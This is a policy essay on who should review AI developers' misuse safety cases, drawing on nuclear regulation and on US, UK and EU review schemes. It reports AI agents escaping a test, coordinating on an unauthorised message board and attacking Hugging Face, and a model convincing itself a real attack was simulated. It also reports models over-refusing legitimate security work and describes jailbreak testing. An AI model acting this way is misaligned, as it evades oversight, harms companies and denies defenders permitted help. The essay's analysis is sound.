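Reorganising regulators is disruptive. Staff have to learn new procedures, some leave, and managers spend time on internal organisation that they could have spent on overseeing reactors. When Fingleton considered moving the regulation of radioactive substances from the Environment Agency to ONR, people objected that the overlap caused little trouble, that the agency was already going through large changes, and that its other staff would lose touch with nuclear sites. The review instead suggested giving ONR the same powers as the Environment Agency, so that the two could agree which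 of them would lead at each site.

Each objection could apply to moving security out of a ministry. French officials who now work closely with the police might lose some of those contacts if they moved to an independent authority. Shared powers might be a reasonable compromise there too, but only if the law says which body leads when the two cannot agree on a leader. Otherwise both may act, or each may wait for the other.

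The argument for merging is stronger for a country building its first regulator than for one that already has two competent bodies, because the new country has few experts to divide between two bodies and no existing organisation to disrupt. France would have to show that its current split causes enough trouble to justify another reorganisation so soon after the last.

### Why the comparison settles so little

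Serious reactor accidents are too rare for accident records to show which structure is better. Suppose 100 reactors have merged regulators, another 100 have split regulators, and we watch both groups for 30 years, or 3,000 reactor-years each. If the merged group has one serious accident per 10,000 reactor-years and the split group has twice that rate, we should expect 0.3 accidents in the merged group and 0.6 in the split group.

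If accidents happen independently, the chance of seeing none in either group is about 41% (e^−0.9). The split group would have more accidents than the merged group only about 36% of the time, the same number about 48% of the time, and fewer about 15% of the time. So even if splitting doubled the risk, 30 years of records would probably not show it. The real effect of regulatory structure is probably much smaller than a doubling.

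Real countries are harder to compare than these imaginary groups. France has one dominant reactor operator, while the United States has many. Countries also differ in their reactor designs, laws, terrorist threats and spending on inspectors. Governments tend to reorganise their regulators after a disaster, when operators and inspectors would have been more careful anyway. If Japanese plants are safer now than in 2010, the merger may have helped, but so may new sea walls, stricter earthquake rules and the memory of the Fukushima accident.

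Counting security breaches would not be a fair way to compare merged and split regulators, because a regulator that inspects thoroughly and publishes its findings will appear to have more breaches than one that does neither. The NRA's severe rating at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa is evidence that the plant's security was bad, but also that the regulator was willing to report it. Much of the information needed for a fair comparison is secret, and probably should be.

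Researchers could learn more by measuring what merging or splitting regulators is supposed to improve. They could compare the number of safety-security conflicts that regulators find before a barrier is built with the number they find afterwards. They could also measure how long a security finding takes to reach the people making a related safety decision. A regulator could publish those delays without revealing anything about the findings.

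## Which parts of an AI misuse argument need a security reviewer

The claims in an AI developer's misuse argument are a better guide to whether one body or two should review it than the record of nuclear regulators, which doesn't settle the question. The claims rest on different kinds of evidence. Estimating how many terrorists want a certain weapon may require intelligence that few people can see, while a skilled outsider with an account and a contract can repeat the tests of how long a filter resists attack.

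### The steps of a misuse argument

The simplest misuse argument is that the model is too weak to help anyone do serious harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case. Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the developer has to argue that its safeguards prevent misuse.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out an argument of the second kind for an imaginary developer. It goes roughly like this:

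1. The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
2. Tests give a cautious estimate of how much work it takes to get past the AI safeguards.
3. With that much extra work, the added risk is below a set threshold, and it would stay there for a month even if the AI safeguards suddenly failed.
4. The developer will correct any dangerous failure within a month.
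5. The AI safeguards will stay in place.
6. The added risk will therefore stay below the threshold.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The first premise therefore sets aside experts and governments, and the developer supports it with experts' judgement of what the model can do. But whether a government would use the model also depends on that government. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It cites the public threat assessment for 2026, in which US intelligence agencies judge that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic can quote the public assessment, but a reviewer with a security clearance might be able to read the reports behind it.

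### Three kinds of secret in one calculation

To get from test results to risk, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. In simplified form, it is:

added harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × (chance of success with the AI model − chance without it)

Attackers' chance of success depends on how long they keep trying. AI safeguards lower that chance by taking up their time, so more of them give up.

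Suppose five people a year attempt an attack, and one in ten of those who persist long enough succeeds. These numbers are invented.

| | Days of work needed | Attackers who persist that long | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 300 | 2% | 0.01 |
| Model without AI safeguards | 100 | 20% | 0.1 |
| Model with AI safeguards | 200 | 5% | 0.025 |

The protected model adds 0.015 successful attacks a year (0.025 − 0.01). If the threshold is 0.02, the developer may release it. But if ten people a year make the attempt instead of five, the model adds 0.03 and fails. It also fails if the AI safeguards delay attackers by only 50 days instead of 100 and 10% of attackers persist for 150 days, because it then adds 0.04.

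Either mistake would reverse the decision, but different people would catch them. Intelligence analysts may know how many people are attempting an attack and how patient they are. Scientists in the relevant field can judge how much work an attack takes and how much harm it would do. People who are good at defeating AI safeguards can judge how many days the safeguards would add.

Each group works with a different kind of sensitive material:

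- State intelligence on threats can expose an informant or an intercepted message if it leaks, so governments restrict it to people with clearances.
- Hazardous technical knowledge could help an attacker wherever it came from. Much of it belongs to civilian scientists, who need vetting and careful handling rules but not necessarily a clearance.
- Details of the developer's defences include a filter's blind spots and working jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer despite its AI safeguards. A confidentiality agreement is often enough for these, and a jailbreak loses most of its value once the developer has fixed the weakness.

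The NRC's Safeguards Information category can cover both the assumed attacker and the plant's defences. A reviewer of AI misuse risk could handle information about attackers separately from information about defences, so that a jailbreak tester would not need to see intelligence reports.

Developers also keep commercial secrets. Anthropic says it redacts parts of a risk report when the text could increase misuse or is commercially sensitive. It asks internal and external reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. This check is useful because a company might be tempted to describe an embarrassing passage as dangerous.

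### What evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Main evidence | Sensitive part | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might misuse the model | Intelligence, past attacks, the developer's records of misuse | State intelligence, users' data | Intelligence analysts, the developer's investigators |
| What harm its help makes possible | Trials with and without the model, expert testing | Hazardous technical knowledge | Scientists in the field, with clearances if the tests use classified knowledge |
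| How well the AI safeguards hold | Attempts by paid testers to defeat them | Jailbreaks, filter design | Jailbreak testers, statisticians |
| Whether anyone can steal the model or remove its AI safeguards | Security tests, access records | Details of defences, intelligence on spies | Security specialists with access to intelligence |
| How fast the developer finds and fixes failures | Logs, drills, past incidents | Weaknesses not yet fixed | Auditors, incident responders |
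| What risk remains | All of the above, plus what rival models can do | Whatever the other claims rely on | Risk analysts, with elected officials or a regulator setting the threshold |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is a real example of such an argument. It rates the risk from the company's models as very low but not negligible for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and as low but substantially uncertain for novel ones.

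The report is weakest on the attackers. Anthropic says it can't easily translate test scores into real danger, partly because it is uncertain about attackers' characteristics and skill. The company does have some evidence that a government may lack, because it can see what its users do. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyber attacks and biology. The company chose the most notable cases, so they don't show how common such misuse is.

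Civilians produced much of the evidence on harm. In one trial, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Every plan contained critical errors. The improvement was about 2.5 times, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but the company applied its stricter protections anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them.

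Civilian experts can also disagree with a developer in public. In a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

Deciding how much help an AI model can give attackers before the risk is too high is, like setting the design basis threat, partly a decision about how much risk to accept, and access to intelligence doesn't entitle anyone to make it alone. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in its August 2026 risk report, from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models may meet the first description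 but not the second.

Anthropic tests its filters by paying outsiders up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many questions. More than 100 people a month take part. They sign a confidentiality agreement and work with only eight harmful questions, so they see no intelligence reports and little hazardous knowledge. Eight questions may not represent everything an attacker would ask, so a biologist has to check the choice of questions, but she doesn't need to know anything about jailbreaks.

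The claim about speed depends on how long an attack takes to prepare. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a jailbreak defeated all the AI safeguards, so a one-month deadline was short enough. That deadline would be far too long for an attack that takes days. Anthropic expects a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

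A promise to keep AI safeguards in place is weak evidence that they are working. According to The Next Web's headline, Anthropic's contractors had 133 million conversations with its models while the biological filters were off. An auditor without a security clearance could check whether a filter is on.

The claim about theft needs a security reviewer most. In the example case, the developer simply judges that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the model's safeguards. Anthropic is more cautious about its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It believes most attackers would find them difficult to steal, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. A thief with the weights can run the model without Anthropic's filters. An intelligence agency may know who is trying to steal the weights and how, which neither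 a biologist nor a jailbreak tester could find out.

The remaining risk also depends on other companies. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. Each company could then truthfully say that it adds little risk while the total keeps rising. Anthropic estimates both its own contribution and the risk if every developer behaved as it does, which makes a rising total easier to notice.

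The only evidence for several steps in the example case is "expert assessment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises another AI safety case for attaching evidence to a claim without explaining how the evidence supports it. The paper also notes that engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases separate. A reviewer used to accident prevention may know how to find a gap in the reasoning but not how an attacker would exploit it.

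### When AI safeguards stop the defenders

AI safeguards can hinder people responding to an emergency, as locked doors did at nuclear plants. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and left a log of more than 17,000 events. The security team tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but the providers blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on the company's own computers.

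In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) writes that the switch delayed the response and that most organisations could not have switched. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It also says that using its own computers kept stolen passwords and similar data in-house, and that the episode is not an argument against AI safeguards.

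Bianco identifies the intruder as an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. If that is right, the break-in was an accident, and protections against deliberate misuse hampered the people cleaning up after it.

The problem extends beyond one company. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US student competition in defending computer networks. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack. Telling a model that the user had permission made it more likely to refuse. There is some reason to discount such statements, since attackers can make them too.

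Verifying who users are works better than asking them. Anthropic and OpenAI both have programmes through which they verify security professionals and then refuse them less often. However, InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports complaints that the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. The example misuse case counts only the harm that the model adds, so it would not record these refusals. A developer could measure them with the same kind of tests and report them beside the misuse results.

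### Locked files and shared weaknesses

Strict protection of model weights can hinder safety research, because outsiders need the weights, or supervised access to them, to study a model's inner workings. Anthropic already applies a related restriction. It released Fable 5 to the public but gave Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, to only a few trusted partners. Scientists outside that group can't measure what the model would do without those safeguards, and the uplift calculation requires that measurement.

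Developers can reduce this conflict by running outsiders' tests on their own computers or by sharing restricted evidence. Anthropic gave non-public material to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and METR still judged that one section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). That section was about AI automating research, not misuse, but a similar arrangement could work for much of a misuse argument.

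Secrecy about a weakness can also leave other developers exposed. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a failure in its testing, presumably the one that affected Hugging Face. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic began checking its own test records two days later and found similar incidents, the earliest from April. In one, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that the environment was simulated. According to the letter, there is no indication that Anthropic would ever have caught the incidents on its own. That is hard to know, but the dates suggest OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search.

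Those incidents were accidents, so publishing them gave attackers little help. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is harder to handle, because publishing it would teach people how to use it. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) suggests that developers report any event that weakens a claim in their argument to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then require every relevant developer to improve its protections. Japan's regulator received the B.5.b briefings and did not pass them on, so the agency would also need a duty to act on what it learned.

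### Where the nuclear and aviation comparison breaks down

An attacker who gets past the guards at one nuclear plant still has to get past different guards at the next, but a jailbreak works immediately on every copy of a model with the same safeguards. The engineer's question of whether two pumps would fail together therefore matters even more for AI safeguards. Two filters trained on the same examples, for instance, may miss the same requests.

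Copying also limits what a regulator can do in an emergency. If a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model about as fast as the TSA banned laptops. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so the review of downloadable models has to come before release.

Models change much faster than power plants. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological AI safeguards as Fable 5, and the hypothetical developer in the example case updates its filters every day. US reactor operators must look for conflicts between safety and security before each change. AI developers can do the same, but an outside reviewer could not keep up with daily updates. The reviewer could instead approve the developer's testing procedure and list the changes that need a fresh review, such as a large gain in capability or the removal of a filter. Feakins and colleagues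 point out that a traditional safety case starts at the design stage and continues until the system is retired, whereas AI safety cases have mostly concerned the decision to release a finished model.

A power reactor mainly makes electricity, but people use a single AI model for medicine, programming and thousands of other things. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. As with the locked doors, reviewers should find out who else needs to get through before adding a barrier. A single design basis threat would not work for AI, because attackers who want a pathogen need different skills from those who want to break into a bank. A developer may also leave out a whole category of threat. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 report, found it odd that Anthropic had excluded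 cyber attacks from its core threats.

Someone misusing a model wants it to work well, unlike a saboteur at a reactor, who wants to break it. The hijacked airliners of 2001 and the plutonium fuel at Catawba are closer comparisons because both could be used as weapons. But a misuser can get access by opening an account, without having to seize anything as a hijacker does, so the rules for insiders are more relevant than the rules for physical barriers.

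The NRC's two tests for who may read restricted information, trustworthiness and need to know, would also suit decisions about who may use unfiltered models. Anthropic has applied them unevenly. Since November 2025 it has exempted employees of large companies from its filters individually, if they can show that they need the exemption. But it is willing to offer a service without those filters to any number of authorised users with US Secret or Top Secret clearances. A clearance is evidence that its holder is trustworthy, but not that the holder's work requires unfiltered answers about biology.

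AI developers have one advantage over nuclear operators. People try to get past AI safeguards every day, so a developer can measure its defences against real opponents instead of guessing from a few attacks elsewhere. These measurements leave out the attempts that nobody noticed. Anthropic had planned to look for these by scanning past conversations with slower, more accurate filters, but according to its February report, it has given this less priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on. It also pays contractors to search criminal markets for jailbreaks, which may reveal some that its filters missed.

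## How security agencies review AI misuse risk today

A full review of a misuse argument would need intelligence analysts, biologists, jailbreak testers and other experts. The US government's main scheme for reviewing new AI models is much narrower. It assesses what a model can do in a cyber attack and gives the most important decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The government finished the scheme's rules in August 2026 but has not published them. Britain and the European Union rely mainly on civilian reviewers, and the British reviewers have published detailed results.

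### How the American review works

President Trump created the scheme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the text of which is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test and design a voluntary framework around it. For a developer, the process should go roughly like this:

1. The government maintains a classified benchmark, a set of tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA Director decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the White House's National Cyber Director and other officials.
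2. The developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building reaches that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model next. The aim is to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer decides when to release the model more widely.

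Suppose a developer wants to give a new model to some banks and electricity companies on 1 October and to the public on 20 October. It would give government testers access from 1 September. These partners would then have 19 days to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers could use the model to look for them. The 30 days end when the partners get access, not at public release, and the order sets no minimum time between the two.

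The order has the NSA Director set the threshold. It is less clear who decides whether an individual model qualifies, because the order only lets developers ask "the Federal Government". The NSA probably decides that too, since it sets the threshold. The Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security share the lead on the scheme, while the Commerce Department, which had earlier agreements to test AI models, is only consulted.

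Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because if the questions leaked, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the NSA. The order lets officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might learn how its model did without seeing the questions.

### How voluntary is it?

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, permit or approval for releasing an AI model. Section 3 therefore gives the testers no power to stop the release, even if they find something alarming on the 29th day.

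The order does not change the government's other powers. On 12 June, ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department's export control bureau sent Anthropic a directive about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within 90 minutes, public access to both models had ended worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a non-profit group's lawsuit over the review framework. The group says the government had never before used this export power to control access to an AI model. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a limited set of trusted partners, and the bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June.

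A developer thinking of skipping the voluntary review would presumably remember the suspension. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, suggests that they consider how the suspension affects companies' compliance.

The review may also be stricter than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The article doesn't identify the models or the people who described the rejections, so it is hard to know whether officials forbade a release or talked a company out of one. VandeHei calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking".

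### The risks it leaves out

The order defines covered frontier models only by their cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but is mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The review also leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, and fraud that does not involve breaking into computers. Section 3 doesn't assign any of these risks to anyone else. Limiting the NSA's role to cyber risks is partly sensible, because it knows a great deal about cyber attacks and has no special knowledge of pathogens.

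Even for cyber attacks, the benchmark covers only the part of a misuse argument that concerns what a model can do. The order does not require anyone to judge how long the developer's safeguards would resist attack. Two equally capable models would get the same designation even if one had strong filters and the other had none. The government might still look at the filters during its 30 days, but the order does not require it to.

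The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers could decline to take part, that the criteria could be too narrow, and that the review could be too short to find the risks. It warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal computer systems could make those systems a target.

Another gap may be that the framework leaves out downloadable models, for which review before release matters most. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering certain models whose developers don't release their code.

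The government treats the theft of AI models separately. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told the NSA and several departments to work with companies on securing data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include sharing information and joint testing. Developers may therefore get help from people who know which spies are after their models, but this help would not be a review that they could fail.

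### The framework that nobody published

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework for testing AI models was ready. The official would not describe its contents and said that, although it was unclassified, the government would not necessarily "broadcast" it to everyone. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that members of Congress were already criticising the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy. The framework was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

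Protect Democracy asked for the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, with some exemptions. It sued four agencies on 1 September, including the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its supporting papers included a declaration from Josh Becker, a California state senator.

By mid-September the group had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse that collects reports of software weaknesses and coordinates repairs. The group did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

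On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, with 60 pages in total, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list:

| Records | Pages | Date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security, a law on sharing cyber threat information, internal deliberations |
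| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberations |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the same law, commercial confidentiality |

The category of internal deliberations also covers legal advice and communications with the President. The list contains no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the partners' names. The government says these come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted for national security purposes. The names could also help a thief, because a small electricity company with early access to a powerful hacking model is probably easier to break into than the company that built it. The criteria for choosing partners would help a thief much less, and without them, businesses that aren't on a developer's customer list can't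 find out whether they could qualify.

The government's case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but in August an official called the framework unclassified. The official may have used the term imprecisely, or the government may have classified the document later. If only some passages are classified, the law normally requires an agency to release the rest when it can separate them. The government says it can't separate out any part of the 60 pages.

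This is hard to believe of a document that presumably explains how a developer applies for a review. An attacker gains little from knowing how long the review takes or who settles a disagreement. The government could black out the threshold and publish the rest, much as it does with the design basis threat for nuclear plants.

The government also cites the withheld draft order as the record that covers the scheme's legal authority, so the public cannot read its account of why it is allowed to run the scheme. A truly voluntary scheme needs little legal authority, since a company is free to let the government test its product. The question of authority becomes serious if officials are actually rejecting models.

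The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for refusing. A judge can read the records in private before deciding, though American judges usually give the government's national security claims a lot of weight.

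Delay also favours the government. Protect Democracy argues that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so each month of litigation lets several more through under rules that outsiders can't read. The group compares this with the response to the Hugging Face break-in in July. OpenAI had published a 37-page report on how its models escaped from a test by 26 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another independent evaluator, published an analysis of about 1,300 transcripts from the AI agents. They found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

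People working to stop models from attacking companies unprompted don't know whether the government tests for this. A benchmark of cyber ability can show that a model is able to attack a company, but not whether it would do so without being asked. The comparison with OpenAI is a little unfair to the government, but the difference between the two cases doesn't justify hiding the procedure. OpenAI was explaining an accident that had already happened, while the framework concerns models that attackers might still want to steal.

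### Testers in the Commerce and Energy departments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the government's main civilian contact for AI developers that want their models tested. The institute's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every leading developer.

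CAISI could in principle review more kinds of misuse than the executive order covers, because its agreements concern major new models in general. But the order gives it little say over covered frontier models, and its independence is in doubt. In November the Associated Press reported that some CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The article calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name. Officials who both test models and brief political staff may find it harder to report a result that embarrasses a favoured company or clears a disfavoured one.

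Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for a reviewer with a security clearance. US law treats most information about their design as classified, even if a private citizen works it out alone. A developer without cleared staff therefore can't check whether its model's answers about bombs are correct, and asking a physicist who lacks a clearance wouldn't help.

Anthropic said in August 2025 that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, had been assessing its Claude models for nuclear proliferation risks since April 2024. The company and the agency had also built a filter to tell worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones, and it was right 96% of the time in early tests. The announcement did not include the agency's findings about Claude itself.

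Under this arrangement, the NNSA can tell a developer which kinds of questions to watch for without explaining the secrets that make them dangerous. The developer can then test a filter for those questions on invented conversations, so the agency doesn't need to read real users' messages. Outsiders still have to trust the NNSA and the developer about how much help the model gave in the first place.

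### What Britain published

The UK's AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, when building its recent tests of cyber ability. It published the results of the hardest test so far on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

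Zero Energy is a simulated company network. Security specialists had reviewed its design, and unlike many such tests, it had no weakness planted for the model to find, so a model had to discover its own way in. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

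GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on this network, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. If the runs were independent, a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 only about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably higher than 78%.

The result is a limited forecast of real attacks because nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off, so the test supports the claim about what harm the models' help makes possible but did not measure how well the safeguards hold. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. The institute, an outside body, had therefore checked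 part of a developer's argument and published its reasons.

Publishing such a result might help attackers by showing that the model is worth jailbreaking. Attackers probably learned little from this one, though, because OpenAI had already given the model its highest risk rating. The result was useful to defenders, and the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

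Britain put its testers in a civilian department, let them consult the intelligence agency's experts, and got a demanding test whose results anybody can read. This is evidence against the argument that an intelligence agency should do the whole job because it has the expertise, even if VandeHei is right that the NSA is now the only US federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models. However, the institute cannot delay a release, and OpenAI had already introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so readers of the report could prepare for the model but could not object to its release.

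### What the European AI Office can demand

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of these reviewers. Those powers come from the EU's AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate the model, including through access to its source code, or appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

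The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold is public, whereas the NSA's is classified. It can be public because knowing it doesn't help an attacker, but it is a much cruder measure. A small model trained on the right material could be better at hacking than a large one trained mostly on novels, and only testing would reveal this.

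The EU also looks at more kinds of misuse. Its code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. Loss of control is mainly a danger of accidents, so the AI Office is closer to a merged safety and security regulator, while the American framework deals only with security.

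Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article doesn't require everyone who reads a misuse argument to have a security clearance. Developers who sign the code send full reports on their models to the AI Office, and publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

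The AI Office's weak point is that it has no intelligence service of its own. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so to judge whether a developer has underestimated how many groups want a biological weapon, the office would need a national intelligence service to share what it knows. French or German officials might be willing to share this with a few people in Brussels, but they are not required to.

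### Who sees the evidence and who can object

| Reviewer | Who sees sensitive evidence | What the public can read | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners under the executive order | Officials with clearances, and developers where the government agrees | The order, but not the framework, threshold or partners | Developers, by staying out |
| CAISI | Its staff, under agreements with developers | Nothing that the agreements guarantee | Developers, by not signing |
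| NNSA | Staff with clearances | What the developer or agency chooses to announce | Developers, by not taking part |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its staff, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre | Reports on selected tests | Anyone, but only by public criticism |
| EU AI Office | Commission staff and experts it appoints | Developers' summaries where necessary | Developers in court, and companies that build on a model by complaint |

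In every row, the developer has the best chance to object. This is a problem when the reviewer is too lenient, because the developer then has no reason to complain. The EU does a little more for outsiders. A company that builds its product on another developer's model can complain to the AI Office that the developer is breaking the rules, and a panel of independent scientists can warn the office about a dangerous model.

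Executive Order 14409 gives no one in the United States a right to challenge a review in court, because its final section says that it creates no legally enforceable rights. Neighbours of a nuclear plant can at least ask for a hearing, as they did at Diablo Canyon, but someone who thinks the NSA has misjudged an AI model can't. Protect Democracy is suing to let the public read the rules, but winning would not let anyone challenge a decision made under them.

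The British institute's published test also shows that, unlike the NNSA's work, much of the work on cyber attacks doesn't depend on classified facts. Reviewers need to keep secret the weaknesses a model finds, but not whether it can break into a well-defended network.

### The NSA and the weak codes

In December 2026 a dispute over cryptography showed how a security agency can have its own interest in a risk it assesses. Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and software updates by making them unreadable or unforgeable without a key. The NSA helps protect American systems that use cryptography, but it also breaks cryptography to read foreign governments' messages.

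While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the government. VandeHei reports that private talks had been going on since the summer, and that the companies hadn't broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had then all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of them said that Anthropic had been waiting since October and that Google's work had nearly stopped in November.

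The NSA was also considering lasting restrictions that might require people in the AI industry to have government clearances for sensitive cryptography work, make it harder for commercial users to look for weaknesses with AI models, and let the NSA see any significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

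The statement doesn't mention a pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This reads like a polite objection to the NSA's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating, saying on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

The NSA had strong reasons to ask for caution. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research, and the companies themselves guard it. Secrecy also matters more for these weaknesses than for a jailbreak, because a developer may be able to fix a jailbreak in days, while replacing an organisation's cryptography usually takes years. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which were among the first to know about the weaknesses, did not expect to finish replacing their own cryptography until the first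 half of 2027.

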